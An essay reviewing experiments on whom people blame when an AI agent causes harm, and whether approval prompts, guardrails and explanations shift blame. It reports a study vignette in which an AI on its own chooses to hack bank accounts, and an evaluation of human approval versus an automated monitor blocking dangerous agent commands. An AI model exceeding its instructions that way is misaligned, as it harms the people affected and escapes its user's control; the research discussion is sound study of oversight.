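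Benk and Sokol think this problem is common. Their example is a hiker who asks an AI which of two paths is shorter. It answers correctly, but the shorter path has no trees to shelter her from a storm, and she slips on the wet ground and is injured. The advice was right about distance, which may not have been what mattered most. They argue that Guo and colleagues' framework works only when the goals and options are already settled, and that an AI may change what its user wants while she uses it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) raises a similar problem with personal and moral advice, which may have no single correct answer.

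This limits the method, but less than Benk and Sokol suggest, because researchers can often ask users what each outcome is worth to them. Suppose a prompt takes ten seconds to answer, and undoing an unwanted calendar entry takes two minutes. If the user cares only about time, the agent should ask whenever the chance that she doesn't want the entry exceeds 10/120, or about 8%. Another user, who dislikes being bypassed, might consider an unrequested entry as bad as losing ten minutes, which lowers the threshold to 10/600, or about 2%. An agent that suits one of these users will score badly with the other, though neither user is mistaken.

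Researchers should collect these values before the user sees what the agent did, and again at the end of the study. Values that stay the same give a usable benchmark. If a week with the agent changes them, researchers have no fixed best choice to score the user against and can only report what she chose and what she thought of it at the time.

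## Do people blame the AI, the user or the developer?

Suppose the office agent has paid the forged invoice, and Dana's manager wants to know whose fault it was. Experiments seem to disagree about whom people blame. In some, people blame a machine more than a person, and in others they hold the person more responsible. Part of the disagreement arises because the experiments compared different things, but part of it is real. None of these experiments added a safety measure to an agent, so they show how people assign blame when there is no prompt or warning.

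In *A Theory of Blame* (2014), the psychologists Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe describe how people assign blame for a bad event. People decide who caused the event, and then whether that party acted intentionally. If so, blame depends on the party's reasons, since a good reason can justify the act. If not, blame depends on whether the party had both the obligation and the capacity to prevent the event.

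The forger acted intentionally and for money, so he is easy to blame. Dana didn't mean to pay him. Her manager would have to ask whether checking new account numbers was part of her job, and whether a check would have exposed the forgery. The same two questions apply to the developer, who could have made the agent compare account numbers. The agent is harder to judge. Someone who thinks it decided to pay may judge it much as they would an employee, while someone who thinks it only ran its program will look for a person who could have stopped it. The theory is about how people blame each other, and studies of AI differ in whether their stories suggest that the AI makes decisions or only runs its program.

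### Who chose the means

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that people blame the AI. Fifty participants read about Henry Brown, who asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated blame on separate scales from 0 to 100, giving the AI 78 and Henry 45. Their explanations fit Malle and colleagues' account fairly well. 26% mentioned intent or whether a party could foresee the outcome, 20% autonomy, and 18% that a party had broken a norm.

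A second study randomly assigned about 160 people to three versions of the story.

| What happens | Blame on the AI | Blame on Henry |
|---|---|---|
| Henry tells the AI to make money by hacking the bank | 47 | 87 |
| Henry tells the AI to make money, and the AI chooses hacking | 74 | 50 |
| Henry mentions his political plans, and the AI decides to raise money and to hack | 73 | 49 |

Most of the blame went to whoever chose the illegal means. Whether the AI had also chosen the goal made no further difference. Only the version in which Henry orders the hacking calls him "a malicious user", so some of the 37 extra points he received may be a reaction to that label.

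In the last version, Henry gave no instruction, yet participants' blame ratings for him still averaged 49 out of 100. The standard deviation was 35, higher than the 29 expected if participants had picked numbers at random. Many must have answered near one end of the scale or the other, so the average does not show that most people thought him half to blame. A manager, an insurer and a customer who read the same incident report could easily reach opposite conclusions about the user.

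These results suggest that Dana's instruction strongly affects how much observers would blame the office agent. They would probably blame it more for going beyond her instruction than for making a payment she had told it to make.

### The same act by a person and by a machine

Henry and the AI did different things, so the gap between 78 and 45 doesn't show whether people blame machines more than humans for the same act. To test that, researchers have to give a person and a machine the same role. Carro and Lagnado did this with a third study, in which the AI gives the instructions and Henry does the hacking. Combined with the second study, it provides blame ratings for both Henry and the AI in each role.

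| Role | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Carries out the ordered hacking | 87 | 47 |
| Asks only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chooses hacking and does it | 94 | 74 |

Humans received 20 to 40 points more blame than AIs in the same role. The AI in the original story got more blame than Henry because it had chosen and committed the crime, and a person who did the same got even more. The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers recruited the two samples separately (their average ages were 38 and 45), so participants weren't randomly assigned to read about a human or an AI hacker. In the reversed stories, the AI also wants money for its own political campaign, which some readers may have found hard to take seriously.

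Experiments on driving suggest the opposite. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), 198 participants each read six stories in which a driver makes a mistake and crashes. Some read about a human driver and others about an automated car that made the same mistakes, and participants blamed the automated car more. A second study with 317 participants also found more blame for machines overall, but its result for simple driving situations was inconclusive. The researchers acknowledge that the differences may look small on a scale of 1 to 100.

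Human and machine drivers both got less blame in harder situations. In the second study, the average was about 73 points per story for simple situations, 61 for unfamiliar ones and 47 for complex ones. This fits the idea that blame depends on the capacity to prevent harm. But capacity can't explain why the machines got more blame, because participants thought the situations were harder for machines and expected machines to make more mistakes. Both beliefs should have led them to blame machines less. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard of driving, which Malle and colleagues would call a stronger obligation. The data neither confirm nor rule this out.

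Other experiments found no difference in how people judged humans and machines. In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado had 298 participants read about a patient who harmed herself a few hours after talking to either an AI or a human therapist. Participants blamed the AI and the human about equally, whether the therapist was warm, followed a script or was uncaring. But with roughly 50 people per version, the study had less than an 80% chance of detecting a difference smaller than about d = 0.56, so it could easily have missed a modest one. In a study with 628 participants, Meier, Wylie and Laham found that breaking a norm affected people's judgments and that the type of agent didn't change this effect.

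The hacking and driving results contradict each other, since both compare a person and a machine in the same role. The most likely explanation is that the hacking stories describe a deliberate crime, while the driving stories describe mistakes. Qiao and colleagues summarise earlier research as showing that people judge humans harshly for their intentions but judge AI systems mainly by outcomes, especially when there is an accident or physical harm. Readers would then blame a human hacker more, because of bad motives they don't fully attribute to an AI. Nobody in a crash has bad motives, so that extra blame is absent.

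This can't be the whole explanation, because Qiao and colleagues also cite a study of plane crashes in which people blamed humans more than AI. The duties that come with a role may matter too. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (Gall and Stanton, 2024) describes an experiment about a drone strike that would stop a terrorist attack but put a child at risk. Participants blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. One interpretation is that participants see a human pilot, but not an AI, as having duties toward a chain of command.

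### A person beside an AI and beside a colleague

The main evidence that people hold the human more responsible comes from *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026). In its four studies, 1,801 participants in total read about a two-member team at a bank that makes a harmful mistake with loan applications, such as discriminating against some applicants. The stories leave out which member caused it. Some participants read about a person working with an AI system and others about a person working with a colleague. They then used sliders to divide responsibility between the two members, with higher numbers meaning more for the person.

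| Study | Who is the person? | Responsibility beside an AI | Responsibility beside a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The participant | 48 | 41 |
| 2, serious harm | An employee | 66 | 51 |
| 2, minor harm | An employee | 65 | 54 |
| 3 | The participant | 59 | 48 |
| 4 | The participant | 56 | 45 |
| 4 | An employee | 64 | 55 |

In each comparison, participants assigned the person 7 to 14 points more responsibility when that person worked with an AI than with a colleague. (The paper gives the figure for serious harm as both 65.59 and 64.59, so the largest difference may be 13.) The consistency is impressive, but the researchers preregistered none of the four studies, and all are about bank lending.

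These results are consistent with the finding that people rated the AI's blame at 78 and Henry's at 45. Nyilasy and colleagues compare the same person across two kinds of teammate, while Carro and Lagnado compare an AI with its user within one incident. Someone can blame an AI more than its user and still blame that user more than if he had worked with a colleague. The first row of the table is close to this case. Participants working with an AI put themselves at 48, slightly on the AI's side of the midpoint, but this was 7 points higher than for participants working with a colleague.

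The stories also describe the AI differently. Henry's AI "took the initiative", while the lending stories leave open who did what. Nyilasy and colleagues argue that, without this information, readers assume that an AI at work has little freedom to choose, so the person must have been in charge. In their second study, participants rated the person as more autonomous when working with an AI than with a colleague, and this statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points of extra responsibility. This is weak evidence that perceived autonomy caused the increase, because participants rated autonomy after responsibility, on the same kind of slider, and may have kept the two answers consistent.

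The averages may also hide a split between two groups of participants. In the minor-harm version of the second study, ratings of the person's responsibility had a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 23 when the teammate was an AI, compared with 54 and 15 when the teammate was a colleague. Suppose 70% of participants divided responsibility equally between the person and the AI, and the other 30% thought that a machine can't be responsible for anything and gave the person all of it. The mean would be 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 100 = 65, and the standard deviation would be 23. Many other patterns would fit these two numbers, but if this one is correct, most participants treated an AI teammate just like a colleague, and a minority rejected the idea that a machine can be responsible. Anyone can check for this split in the study's published data.

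Nyilasy and colleagues go too far in treating an even split as the right answer and the extra points as unjustified. The stories don't specify whether the employee could overrule the AI, but in most banks she could, and a reader who assumes so has a reason to hold her more responsible. Their sliders also measured responsibility rather than blame, which is narrower. Dana may be responsible for the company's payments because they are her job, without being at fault for a particular forgery.

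In the fourth study, participants assigned themselves 8 to 10 points less responsibility when they imagined being in the team than they assigned somebody else, whether the teammate was an AI or a colleague. This difference is about as large as the effect of the AI. Dana and her manager might therefore disagree about her share of the responsibility for the forged invoice, even if both believed that working with an agent increased it.

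Research on shared control of cars uses stories that specify who made the mistake. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues had people read about a car that kills a pedestrian while a main driver and a back-up driver share control. Each driver could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was human or not. When a person and a machine both made errors, they blamed the machine less. The office agent with an approval prompt resembles this case, because the agent proposes a bad payment and Dana fails to stop it. If the result carries over from cars, observers would blame the agent less than its error alone would deserve.

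### When the developer is on the list

A study that measures blame only for the AI and its user can't show how much people would have blamed the developer. The few studies that include developers suggest that people often blame them a lot.

Carro and Lagnado added a developer to two versions of the hacking story. In the version where Henry orders the hacking, the developer knew from tests that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, and released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants rated Henry's blame at 88, the developer's at 78 and the AI's at 49. In the version where the AI chooses hacking, the developer had not done enough security testing. The developer got the most blame, at 82, followed by the AI at 68 and Henry at 36. Even when participants blamed the AI heavily, they also blamed a human party, so their answers did not show the "responsibility gap" that worries some philosophers,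 in which nobody can be held responsible for what an autonomous system does.

However, the developer was careless in both versions. It was obliged to test the system and act on the results, and it could have prevented the harm. Its high ratings show how people judge a negligent developer, and one that had tested thoroughly might have received far less blame.

Henry's rating of 36 is lower than the 50 he got in the same situation when the story didn't mention a developer, while the AI's rating didn't change significantly. Carro and Lagnado conclude that a developer takes blame away from the user but not from the AI. The evidence for this difference is weak. When they tested directly whether the developer affected the user's blame more than the AI's, the result was not significant. The two groups were also recruited separately, and their stories differed in other ways, as only the story with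 the developer has Henry leave the AI unsupervised while he goes shopping.

They found a clearer drop in Henry's rating when they described the AI as two parts, a language model that plans and a tool that acts. When the AI chose the hacking, the tool got 79, the language model 70 and Henry only 28. Participants seem to have had a rough total in mind, even though they rated each party on its own scale and could have given Henry 50 again without lowering anyone else's rating. This comparison also uses a separate sample, but it gives researchers a reason to list the same parties in every version of a story.

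A fixed total makes such shifts unavoidable. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) tested whether companies escape blame when an AI seems to have a mind. Participants read about real or realistic failures, such as an AI showing violent videos to a small child. In some versions, the AI had a name and a personality. One was described as "Tony", who was aware of his situation and played the guitar.

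| How participants answered | AI, plain | AI, humanlike | Company, plain AI | Company, humanlike AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings from 1 to 7 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Shares of 100% | 5.8% | 10.2% | 29.5% | 23.2% |

Participants gave a humanlike AI more blame both when they divided responsibility into shares and when they rated each party separately. The company got less blame only when the shares had to add up to 100%, which is weak evidence that participants saw it as less at fault. With separate ratings, its blame rose slightly, though not significantly. The result for shares is also statistically borderline, because its p-value of .045 comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only a change in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test would give about .09. The wording also differed between the two methods, since participants divided "responsibility" but rated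 who was "at fault".

In the first of Joo's three studies, participants gave the AI 8% of the responsibility, compared with 40% for the programmer, 35% for the company and 17% for the government. These shares are not directly comparable with the AI's rating of 78 out of 100 in the hacking story. Converting the ratings from the hacking story with the careless developer into shares gives the developer 44%, the AI 37% and Henry 19%. Joo's study listed more human parties, which probably explains some of the remaining gap between 37% and 8%. The difference between the stories may explain more, because an AI that mislabels photos or ranks people badly for vaccines is easier to see as a faulty product than one that decides to rob a bank.

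The case of an AI therapist falls somewhere between these two. In Qiao and colleagues' study, participants who read about an uncaring human therapist blamed him more than they blamed the head of the helpline, who trained its staff. When the therapist was an AI, they blamed it, its developer and the clinician who had recommended it about equally. Participants blamed the AI therapist no less than the human one, but they put more of the blame on the people around it.

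In all of these experiments, participants blamed the developer about as much as the AI, or more. This result is more consistent than any result about the AI and the user. An experiment that includes only the AI and the user may therefore leave out the party that people would blame most.

### When the machine only gives advice

In Longin and colleagues' driving scenario, the AI assistant only alerts or advises the driver. Participants mostly described it as a tool but still held it partly responsible. After a crash, they rated an active assistant's responsibility 47 points higher than an inactive one's, on a scale from −100 to 100, and rated the driver's 28 points lower when the assistant was active. The assistant's rating was still 68 points below the driver's. When the driver avoided the crash, participants rated the active assistant and the driver about equally responsible, so the AI received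 a larger share of the credit than of the blame.

After a crash, the machine gained more responsibility than the driver lost, so participants were not simply moving a fixed amount from one to the other.

Longin and colleagues then ran a smaller study in which 194 people read about a purely mechanical warning system. They found no significant change for the system or the driver, and concluded that people share responsibility with an AI but not with an ordinary tool. The evidence supports this conclusion for the machine, since being active raised the AI's rating by 47 points and lowered the mechanical system's by 14, a difference far too large to be chance. It doesn't support the conclusion for the driver. His rating fell by 28 points with the active AI (95% confidence interval 17 to 38) and by 17 with the active mechanical system (6 to 29), and these intervals overlap widely. Calling a warning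 system "AI" may therefore make the machine look more responsible without making the user look less responsible.

### Blame for one's own failures

In the studies described so far, participants read about an incident. In Gall and Stanton's experiment, 31 people instead worked with an artificial teammate in a simple air-traffic game. They guided aircraft past a danger zone while the teammate suggested routes, which they could accept, reject or ignore. The teammates all had the same error rates, but they looked either human or machine-like and wore the stars of a lower, equal or higher military rank. Each participant played 24 rounds of up to 40 seconds and divided the blame after each one. The experiment recorded both how participants responded to the teammate's suggestions and whom they blamed.

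Participants accepted more advice from humanlike and lower-ranked teammates, and took more of the blame for the team's failures themselves. The effect of rank fits the idea that whoever has more authority gets more blame, because they have more of an obligation to catch a lower-ranked teammate's mistakes. Gall and Stanton cite two earlier studies in which people similarly took more responsibility for failures when they worked with a robot subordinate or peer, and blamed the robot more when it was their supervisor.

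The effect of a humanlike appearance is harder to reconcile with Joo's result that a humanlike AI gets more blame. This experiment gave the AI a face and a voice, whereas Joo described an AI with a mind and hobbies. Also, a participant who has just accepted a teammate's suggestion may feel that the decision was hers, whereas someone who reads about a child watching violent videos had no part in it. The experiment had 31 unpaid volunteers playing a game with nothing at stake, so it is more useful as a model for future studies than as evidence about workplaces. A larger version could compare rounds in which people accepted a bad suggestion with rounds in which they ignored a good one, to see whether following the agent changes how much they blame it.

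### A design that could settle the dispute

The experiments' results differ partly because each experiment varied something the others held constant. A single study could vary the kind of assistant and who chose the harmful step, and measure blame for the AI, the user and the developer in every condition.

Suppose Dana's assistant is either an AI agent or Sam, a temporary worker from a staffing agency. The company wants to spend less this month but pays a $4,200 penalty because of a cancelled timber order. The story has three versions.

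| Who chose to cancel? | Text |
|---|---|
| Dana | "Dana told the assistant to cancel the timber order, and it did." |
| The assistant | "Dana told the assistant to reduce this month's spending. The assistant decided to cancel the timber order." |
| Not stated | "Dana and the assistant worked on reducing this month's spending. The supplier received a cancellation from the company." |

With two kinds of assistant, this makes six stories. The researchers randomly assign each participant to one story, and half the participants read "you" in place of Dana's name. Participants separately rate the blame for Dana, the assistant, and the organisation behind the assistant, which is the developer for the agent and the staffing agency for Sam. In all six stories, that organisation failed to teach the assistant to check for penalties. Participants then divide 100 points of blame among the three parties,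 so the researchers can see whether a party loses blame only when the total is fixed.

If people assume that a human is in charge unless told otherwise, Dana will get more blame when paired with the AI than with Sam in stories that don't say who cancelled the order. That difference should shrink in stories that say the assistant decided. Detecting a change of 0.35 standard deviations in that difference takes about 260 people per story, or 1,560 in total, by the sample-size formula for a difference between two differences.

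The study would also need to include both honest mistakes, such as the cancelled order, and deliberate wrongs, such as an inflated insurance claim. If participants blame the AI more for the mistakes but Sam more for the wrongs, then the results of the driving experiments hold for mistakes and those of the hacking experiments hold for deliberate wrongs. If participants blame Sam more for both, the extra blame on machines is probably specific to cars.

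## Do safety measures change who is blamed?

Suppose the office agent's developer responds to the forged invoice by adding an approval prompt. Some people would worry that, because she clicked "allow", Dana will now be blamed for failures she had no real chance of preventing. Others would worry that she and her company will use the prompt as an excuse, saying the system should have caught the problem.

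Elish named the worry about users in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2016; final journal version 2019), which studied several high-profile accidents with automated systems and the media coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) describes a legal counterpart, the "liability sink". The nearest operator is often the easiest party to sue, though often not the most culpable. Accident cases can show that this happens, but not how often, or whether giving the operator a formal check makes it worse.

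Joo illustrates the opposite worry with a case from 2020, when Stanford Medical Center offered early vaccine doses to only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians but included some administrators and remote workers. Its leaders apologised and blamed "very complex algorithms".

Elish's worry is partly about whom people blame and partly about who deserves blame, and experiments can test only the first part. Even if 80% of participants blame Dana, she may have done nothing wrong. On a common philosophical view, a person is responsible for a harm only if she contributed to it and understood enough to have acted differently. An experiment therefore supports the whole worry only if participants blame a user who could not have prevented the harm.

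### Limiting what the user can choose

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022), Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues report that people blame drivers even for crashes the drivers could not reasonably avoid. The researchers consider this unfair because drivers have trouble taking over immediately when the automation fails.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) varied how much choice people had when overseeing an autonomous delivery drone. In the experiment, 274 people oversaw ten simulated flights and had seven seconds to choose a response when the drone got into trouble. The screen always listed six actions, but for some participants an AI had greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. Everyone could also reject all the actions. Afterwards, participants rated how responsible they, the AI and its developer were.

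Participants left with only one action to choose from felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from each other. The single-action group also made better decisions, but cutting the list to four or two actions did not significantly improve them. According to the paper's abstract, ratings of the AI and the developer stayed the same, but the results section includes a significant difference in ratings of the AI between the single-action and six-action groups.

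On the single-action screen, as in an approval prompt, the AI proposes one action and the user accepts or rejects it. But rejecting the action could not save the drone, and participants rejected everything in fewer than 2% of decisions. Dana, by contrast, stops the payment and keeps the money when she clicks "deny". The drone result therefore applies better to prompts where refusing is not a real alternative, such as when the rent is due today and the agent offers only one way to pay it.

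On the last flight, every action led to a crash. Participants with several actions to choose from felt more responsible than those with only one, even though no choice could have saved that drone. This fits Elish's worry, except that here people held themselves responsible. But participants answered the questions only once, after all ten flights, and those with several actions had made more mistakes on the first nine. Some of their extra sense of responsibility may have been for crashes they could have avoided. A study could test how responsible people feel for an unavoidable crash by asking about the last crash alone and telling a random half of participants that no action would have worked.

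### Overruling the AI, and checking first

In several experiments on medical malpractice, members of the public act as jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one with more than 1,300 participants. In one of its two cases, a radiologist misses bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The mistake is the same in every version, but the AI's role varies.

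| What jurors read | Share who sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Jurors were considerably harsher on a radiologist who overruled an AI that had correctly flagged a scan than on one who had no AI. This is understandable, because the warning gave the radiologist more reason to look again. A hospital that adds such a warning therefore also gives the patient's lawyer new evidence.

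Telling jurors the AI's error rate helped the radiologist. The lead researcher, Michael Bernstein, suggests that people think of AI as magic and feel more sympathy for doctors who contradict it once they learn that it makes mistakes. His suggestion can't explain the fall from 50% to 33%, because the radiologist and the AI agreed in those versions. Perhaps learning that the AI regularly misses bleeds made the bleed in this case seem harder to spot.

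The same team then tested a change in the radiologist's routine in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. In this experiment, 282 people acting as jurors read about a radiologist who misses a bleed that the AI has flagged. The radiologist reads the scan either once, after seeing the AI's result, or twice, before and after seeing it. Jurors decided that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care in 74.7% of single-read cases and 52.9% of double-read cases (p = .0002). The double-read figure was close to the 56% from the earlier experiment's version without AI, though the two experiments used different participants.

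This is good evidence that a checking step can lower the blame on a user even when it fails to prevent the harm. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* acknowledges that the researchers did not study why. Jurors may have given credit for the extra work, or for forming an opinion before the AI could influence it. Testing a version in which the radiologist reads the scan twice after seeing the AI's result would distinguish between these explanations. If the independent opinion matters most, Dana would be better protected by having to record her own view of an invoice before seeing the agent's proposal. If the extra work matters most, a second look at any point would be enough.

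Other experiments varied whether the human followed the AI. *When Humans Collaborate with AI* (Gill, Mahmood and colleagues, 2023) reports four, about medical triage, tax filing and grading students. Participants gave the human more blame for a bad outcome, and more credit for a good one, when the human had overruled the AI than when the human had followed it. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* describes a similar design, in which a cancer patient comes to harm after chemotherapy. The story varies whether the AI recommended a standard dose and whether the physician accepted its advice. According to the paper's title, following the AI's advice can reduce malpractice liability.

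This creates a bad incentive for a user whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose Dana denies a genuine payment and the timber supplier stops delivering. If the pattern holds in offices, her manager will blame her more for that than for approving a payment the agent wrongly proposed. A user who expects this has a reason to click "allow" when in doubt. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, makes the same point about doctors, and adds that patients then bear the cost of unnecessary follow-up tests.

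None of these experiments tests whether giving somebody the power to overrule an AI makes people blame her more. In all of them, the human has that power, and the stories differ in how she uses it. To test Elish's worry, researchers would need to compare her with an employee who sees the AI's decision but cannot change it, and with one who is allowed to overrule it but has ten seconds per case. If people blame the rushed employee as much as one with plenty of time, they are blaming her for having the power, whether or not she could use it.

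### Explanations and the poisoned friend

An explanation might shift blame to the user by giving her a chance to notice that the AI is wrong. *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Forestly, an app that identifies mushrooms. In the first experiment, 410 people saw photographs of 15 mushrooms, along with the app's advice, and decided which to pick. A random half also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the photograph that most influenced the AI's output and showed similar pictures from its training data.

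Participants then imagined that they had picked a mushroom on the AI's recommendation and given it to a friend, who was poisoned. They rated the blame on the AI and on themselves from 1 ("no blame at all") to 7 ("the greatest possible amount of blame"). The second experiment, with 501 people and ten mushrooms, tested each type of explanation separately and added a third type, which labelled the highlighted parts with words.

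| Experiment | Explanation | Blame on the AI | Blame on oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 4.15 | 5.34 |
| First | Highlighting and similar pictures | 3.72 | 5.53 |
| Second | None | 4.72 | 4.61 |
| Second | Highlighting | 4.53 | 4.71 |
| Second | Similar pictures | 4.62 | 4.95 |
| Second | Highlighting with labels | 4.60 | 4.74 |

In the first experiment, explanations lowered blame on the AI by d = 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.44) but did not significantly change self-blame. In the second experiment, none of the explanations significantly changed either rating, and the differences in blame on the AI were only d = 0.06 to 0.12. The largest change was a rise in self-blame of d = 0.25 among participants shown similar pictures, but this was not significant after correction for testing several groups (p = .15).

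The researchers accurately report this as a failure to replicate, but the second experiment was not a strong test. With about 125 people per group, each comparison had at best an even chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the first experiment. A rough pooling of both experiments, which assumes that all the explanations work equally well, gives a reduction in blame on the AI of about d = 0.17, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.31. Explanations probably lower blame on the AI slightly or not at all.

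The story may also have weakened the effect. Participants saw explanations for the mushrooms in the task, but the story included none for the mushroom that poisoned the friend, so they had to imagine whether an explanation would have revealed the mistake. A stronger test would show the poisonous mushroom with an explanation that either looks convincing or highlights something irrelevant, such as a patch of grass.

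A smaller piece of evidence is *The blame game* (Schneider, 2023), a master's thesis about managers who decide together with an AI. It found no significant difference in blame between an AI that explained itself and one that did not.

In the second mushroom experiment, most participants explained blame in their written answers by appealing to what each party should or could have done. One wrote that developers "must check their app", and another that he or she could have asked an expert. These answers fit Malle and colleagues' theory that blame for an accident depends on obligation and capacity. The statistical support is weaker. Participants who thought they could have recognised the mistake blamed themselves more, but the correlation was only 0.17. The researchers did not vary obligation or capacity, so participants who already felt guilty may have concluded afterwards that they should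 have noticed.

Participants blamed themselves (4.74) and the AI (4.63) about equally, the developers less (4.27), and the friend who ate the mushroom least (3.70). In the hacking stories, a careless developer got more blame than the AI. The results may differ because the mushroom story doesn't mention any wrongdoing by the developers.

### Blaming the chatbot at work

In the second mushroom experiment, the correlation between how much participants blamed the AI and how much they blamed themselves was 0.01. If they had used the AI as a scapegoat, those who blamed it more should have blamed themselves less. Gill and colleagues also found no evidence that people shifted blame to the AI after bad outcomes, although people did claim more of the credit after good ones. But participants in these studies had much less to gain from an excuse than an employee facing an angry customer.

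*AI as A Scapegoat* (Chen, Yang and Fu, 2025) studies such employees at a Chinese company that sells through the online marketplace Taobao. According to Business Fundas, a business blog, the company makes smart bathroom fittings, and when a customer-service worker does not reply within two seconds, a chatbot takes over until the worker returns. If the customer then complains about a wrong delivery date, the worker can blame the automated system.

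The researchers collected three months of chats from 2024 and used a language model to flag messages in which workers blamed the chatbot. Three postgraduate students checked 200 conversations and agreed almost completely with the model's labels. The researchers plan to compare conversations in which the worker blamed the chatbot with those in which the worker didn't, looking at the tone of customers' messages and whether customers buy something within two days. They expect customers to feel better about a worker who blames the chatbot but to buy less from the company.

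These are predictions. The paper is a short report on work in progress, and its abstract gives no results. It documents workers blaming a chatbot in real conversations, which experiments with imagined incidents can't do. It does not show that the blame was undeserved, because the chatbot may have given the wrong date. The researchers could check this in the transcripts by recording who made each mistake.

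The effect on customers will be harder to isolate. The researchers use short-term changes in how often each worker blames the chatbot to separate the effect of blaming from that of the worker's general manner. But a worker who blames the chatbot more during a bad week may also be slower or ruder that week, and customers would react to that too.

The study also did not vary a safety measure. A company could test one by showing customers, in a random half of conversations, whether the worker or the chatbot wrote each message. If workers blamed the chatbot less often for their own mistakes in those conversations, showing who wrote each message would be an inexpensive protection against scapegoating.

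### Would guardrails move blame to the user?

Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people hold a human more responsible alongside an AI because they see the AI as less autonomous. One reason they give for this perception is guardrails, which are rules that limit what an AI can do. If they are right, adding guardrails should shift responsibility to the human, and a developer who restricts the office agent for safety would expose Dana to more blame. Nyilasy and colleagues did not vary guardrails, nor did any of the experiments above, and there may be no published test of this prediction.

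The drone experiment comes closest, but its limits applied to the person, who then felt less responsible. That fits the broader idea that people are more responsible when they have more freedom to choose. The same idea predicts that Dana would feel more responsible when the limits apply to the agent.

Researchers could test this with two versions of the forged-invoice story in which the agent pays without asking. One version adds a sentence: "The developer has set up the agent so that it cannot pay more than $10,000 or delete any emails." Neither rule would have stopped the $4,200 payment, and Dana does the same thing in both versions. Adding an approval prompt instead would not work because it would also change what she does.

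Participants would give Dana, the agent and the developer separate ratings for blame and responsibility. Other participants would rate how free the agent was to make its own decisions, so that nobody adjusts one answer to fit another. If the rules don't make the agent seem less free, the story has not created the condition the theory is about. If they do but Dana's responsibility does not rise, that counts against the theory. A rise for the developer alone would fit Malle and colleagues better, since a developer who blocked large payments could also have blocked payments to new accounts.

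The test needs a lot of people because the expected effect is small. In Nyilasy and colleagues' second study, perceived autonomy accounted for about 5 points of the human's extra responsibility when an AI replaced a colleague. If guardrails change perceived autonomy half as much as that replacement did, Dana's responsibility would rise by 2.5 points out of 100, or about d = 0.13 given the spread of ratings in that study. Detecting this takes about 930 people per version, so finding no difference with 130 per version would be little evidence against the theory.

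## Do approval prompts and permission rules make delegation safer?

An approval prompt may leave Dana with more of the blame for a bad payment. That would be easier to defend if the prompt also stopped bad payments. Supporters argue that Dana should decide because she and her company bear the consequences. She may also have information the agent lacks, such as that the timber supplier always phones before changing banks. Critics reply that someone who answers forty prompts in a morning soon stops reading them. Psychologists call this habituation, meaning that people pay less attention to a signal that keeps turning out to be harmless. A prompt doesn't protect Dana if she doesn't read it, but it still takes up her time and leaves a record of her consent.

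Agents differ in how often they ask for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes agents that ask before every action and agents that ask once about a whole plan. Others ask only when an action matches a list of dangerous patterns, or when their own confidence is low. Users can also write permission rules in advance, such as "never pay a new account", so that the agent doesn't need to ask.

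### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

The most striking evidence against prompts comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom the company hired through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment and knew that they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Approving it did not run anything dangerous.)

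Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic compared them with "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two, the tester or auto mode, stopped the command. The rest of the table can be calculated from the totals.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
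|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had reviewed every command that auto mode let through, they would have caught only six more, raising the total from 937 to 943.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with habituation. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. It also doesn't say how many testers saw the command that late, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for the 5%. Fatigue within a session also can't explain why about 83% approved the command early on. Those testers may have brought the habit from their own work, failed to recognise the danger, or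 not cared what happened in a test environment.

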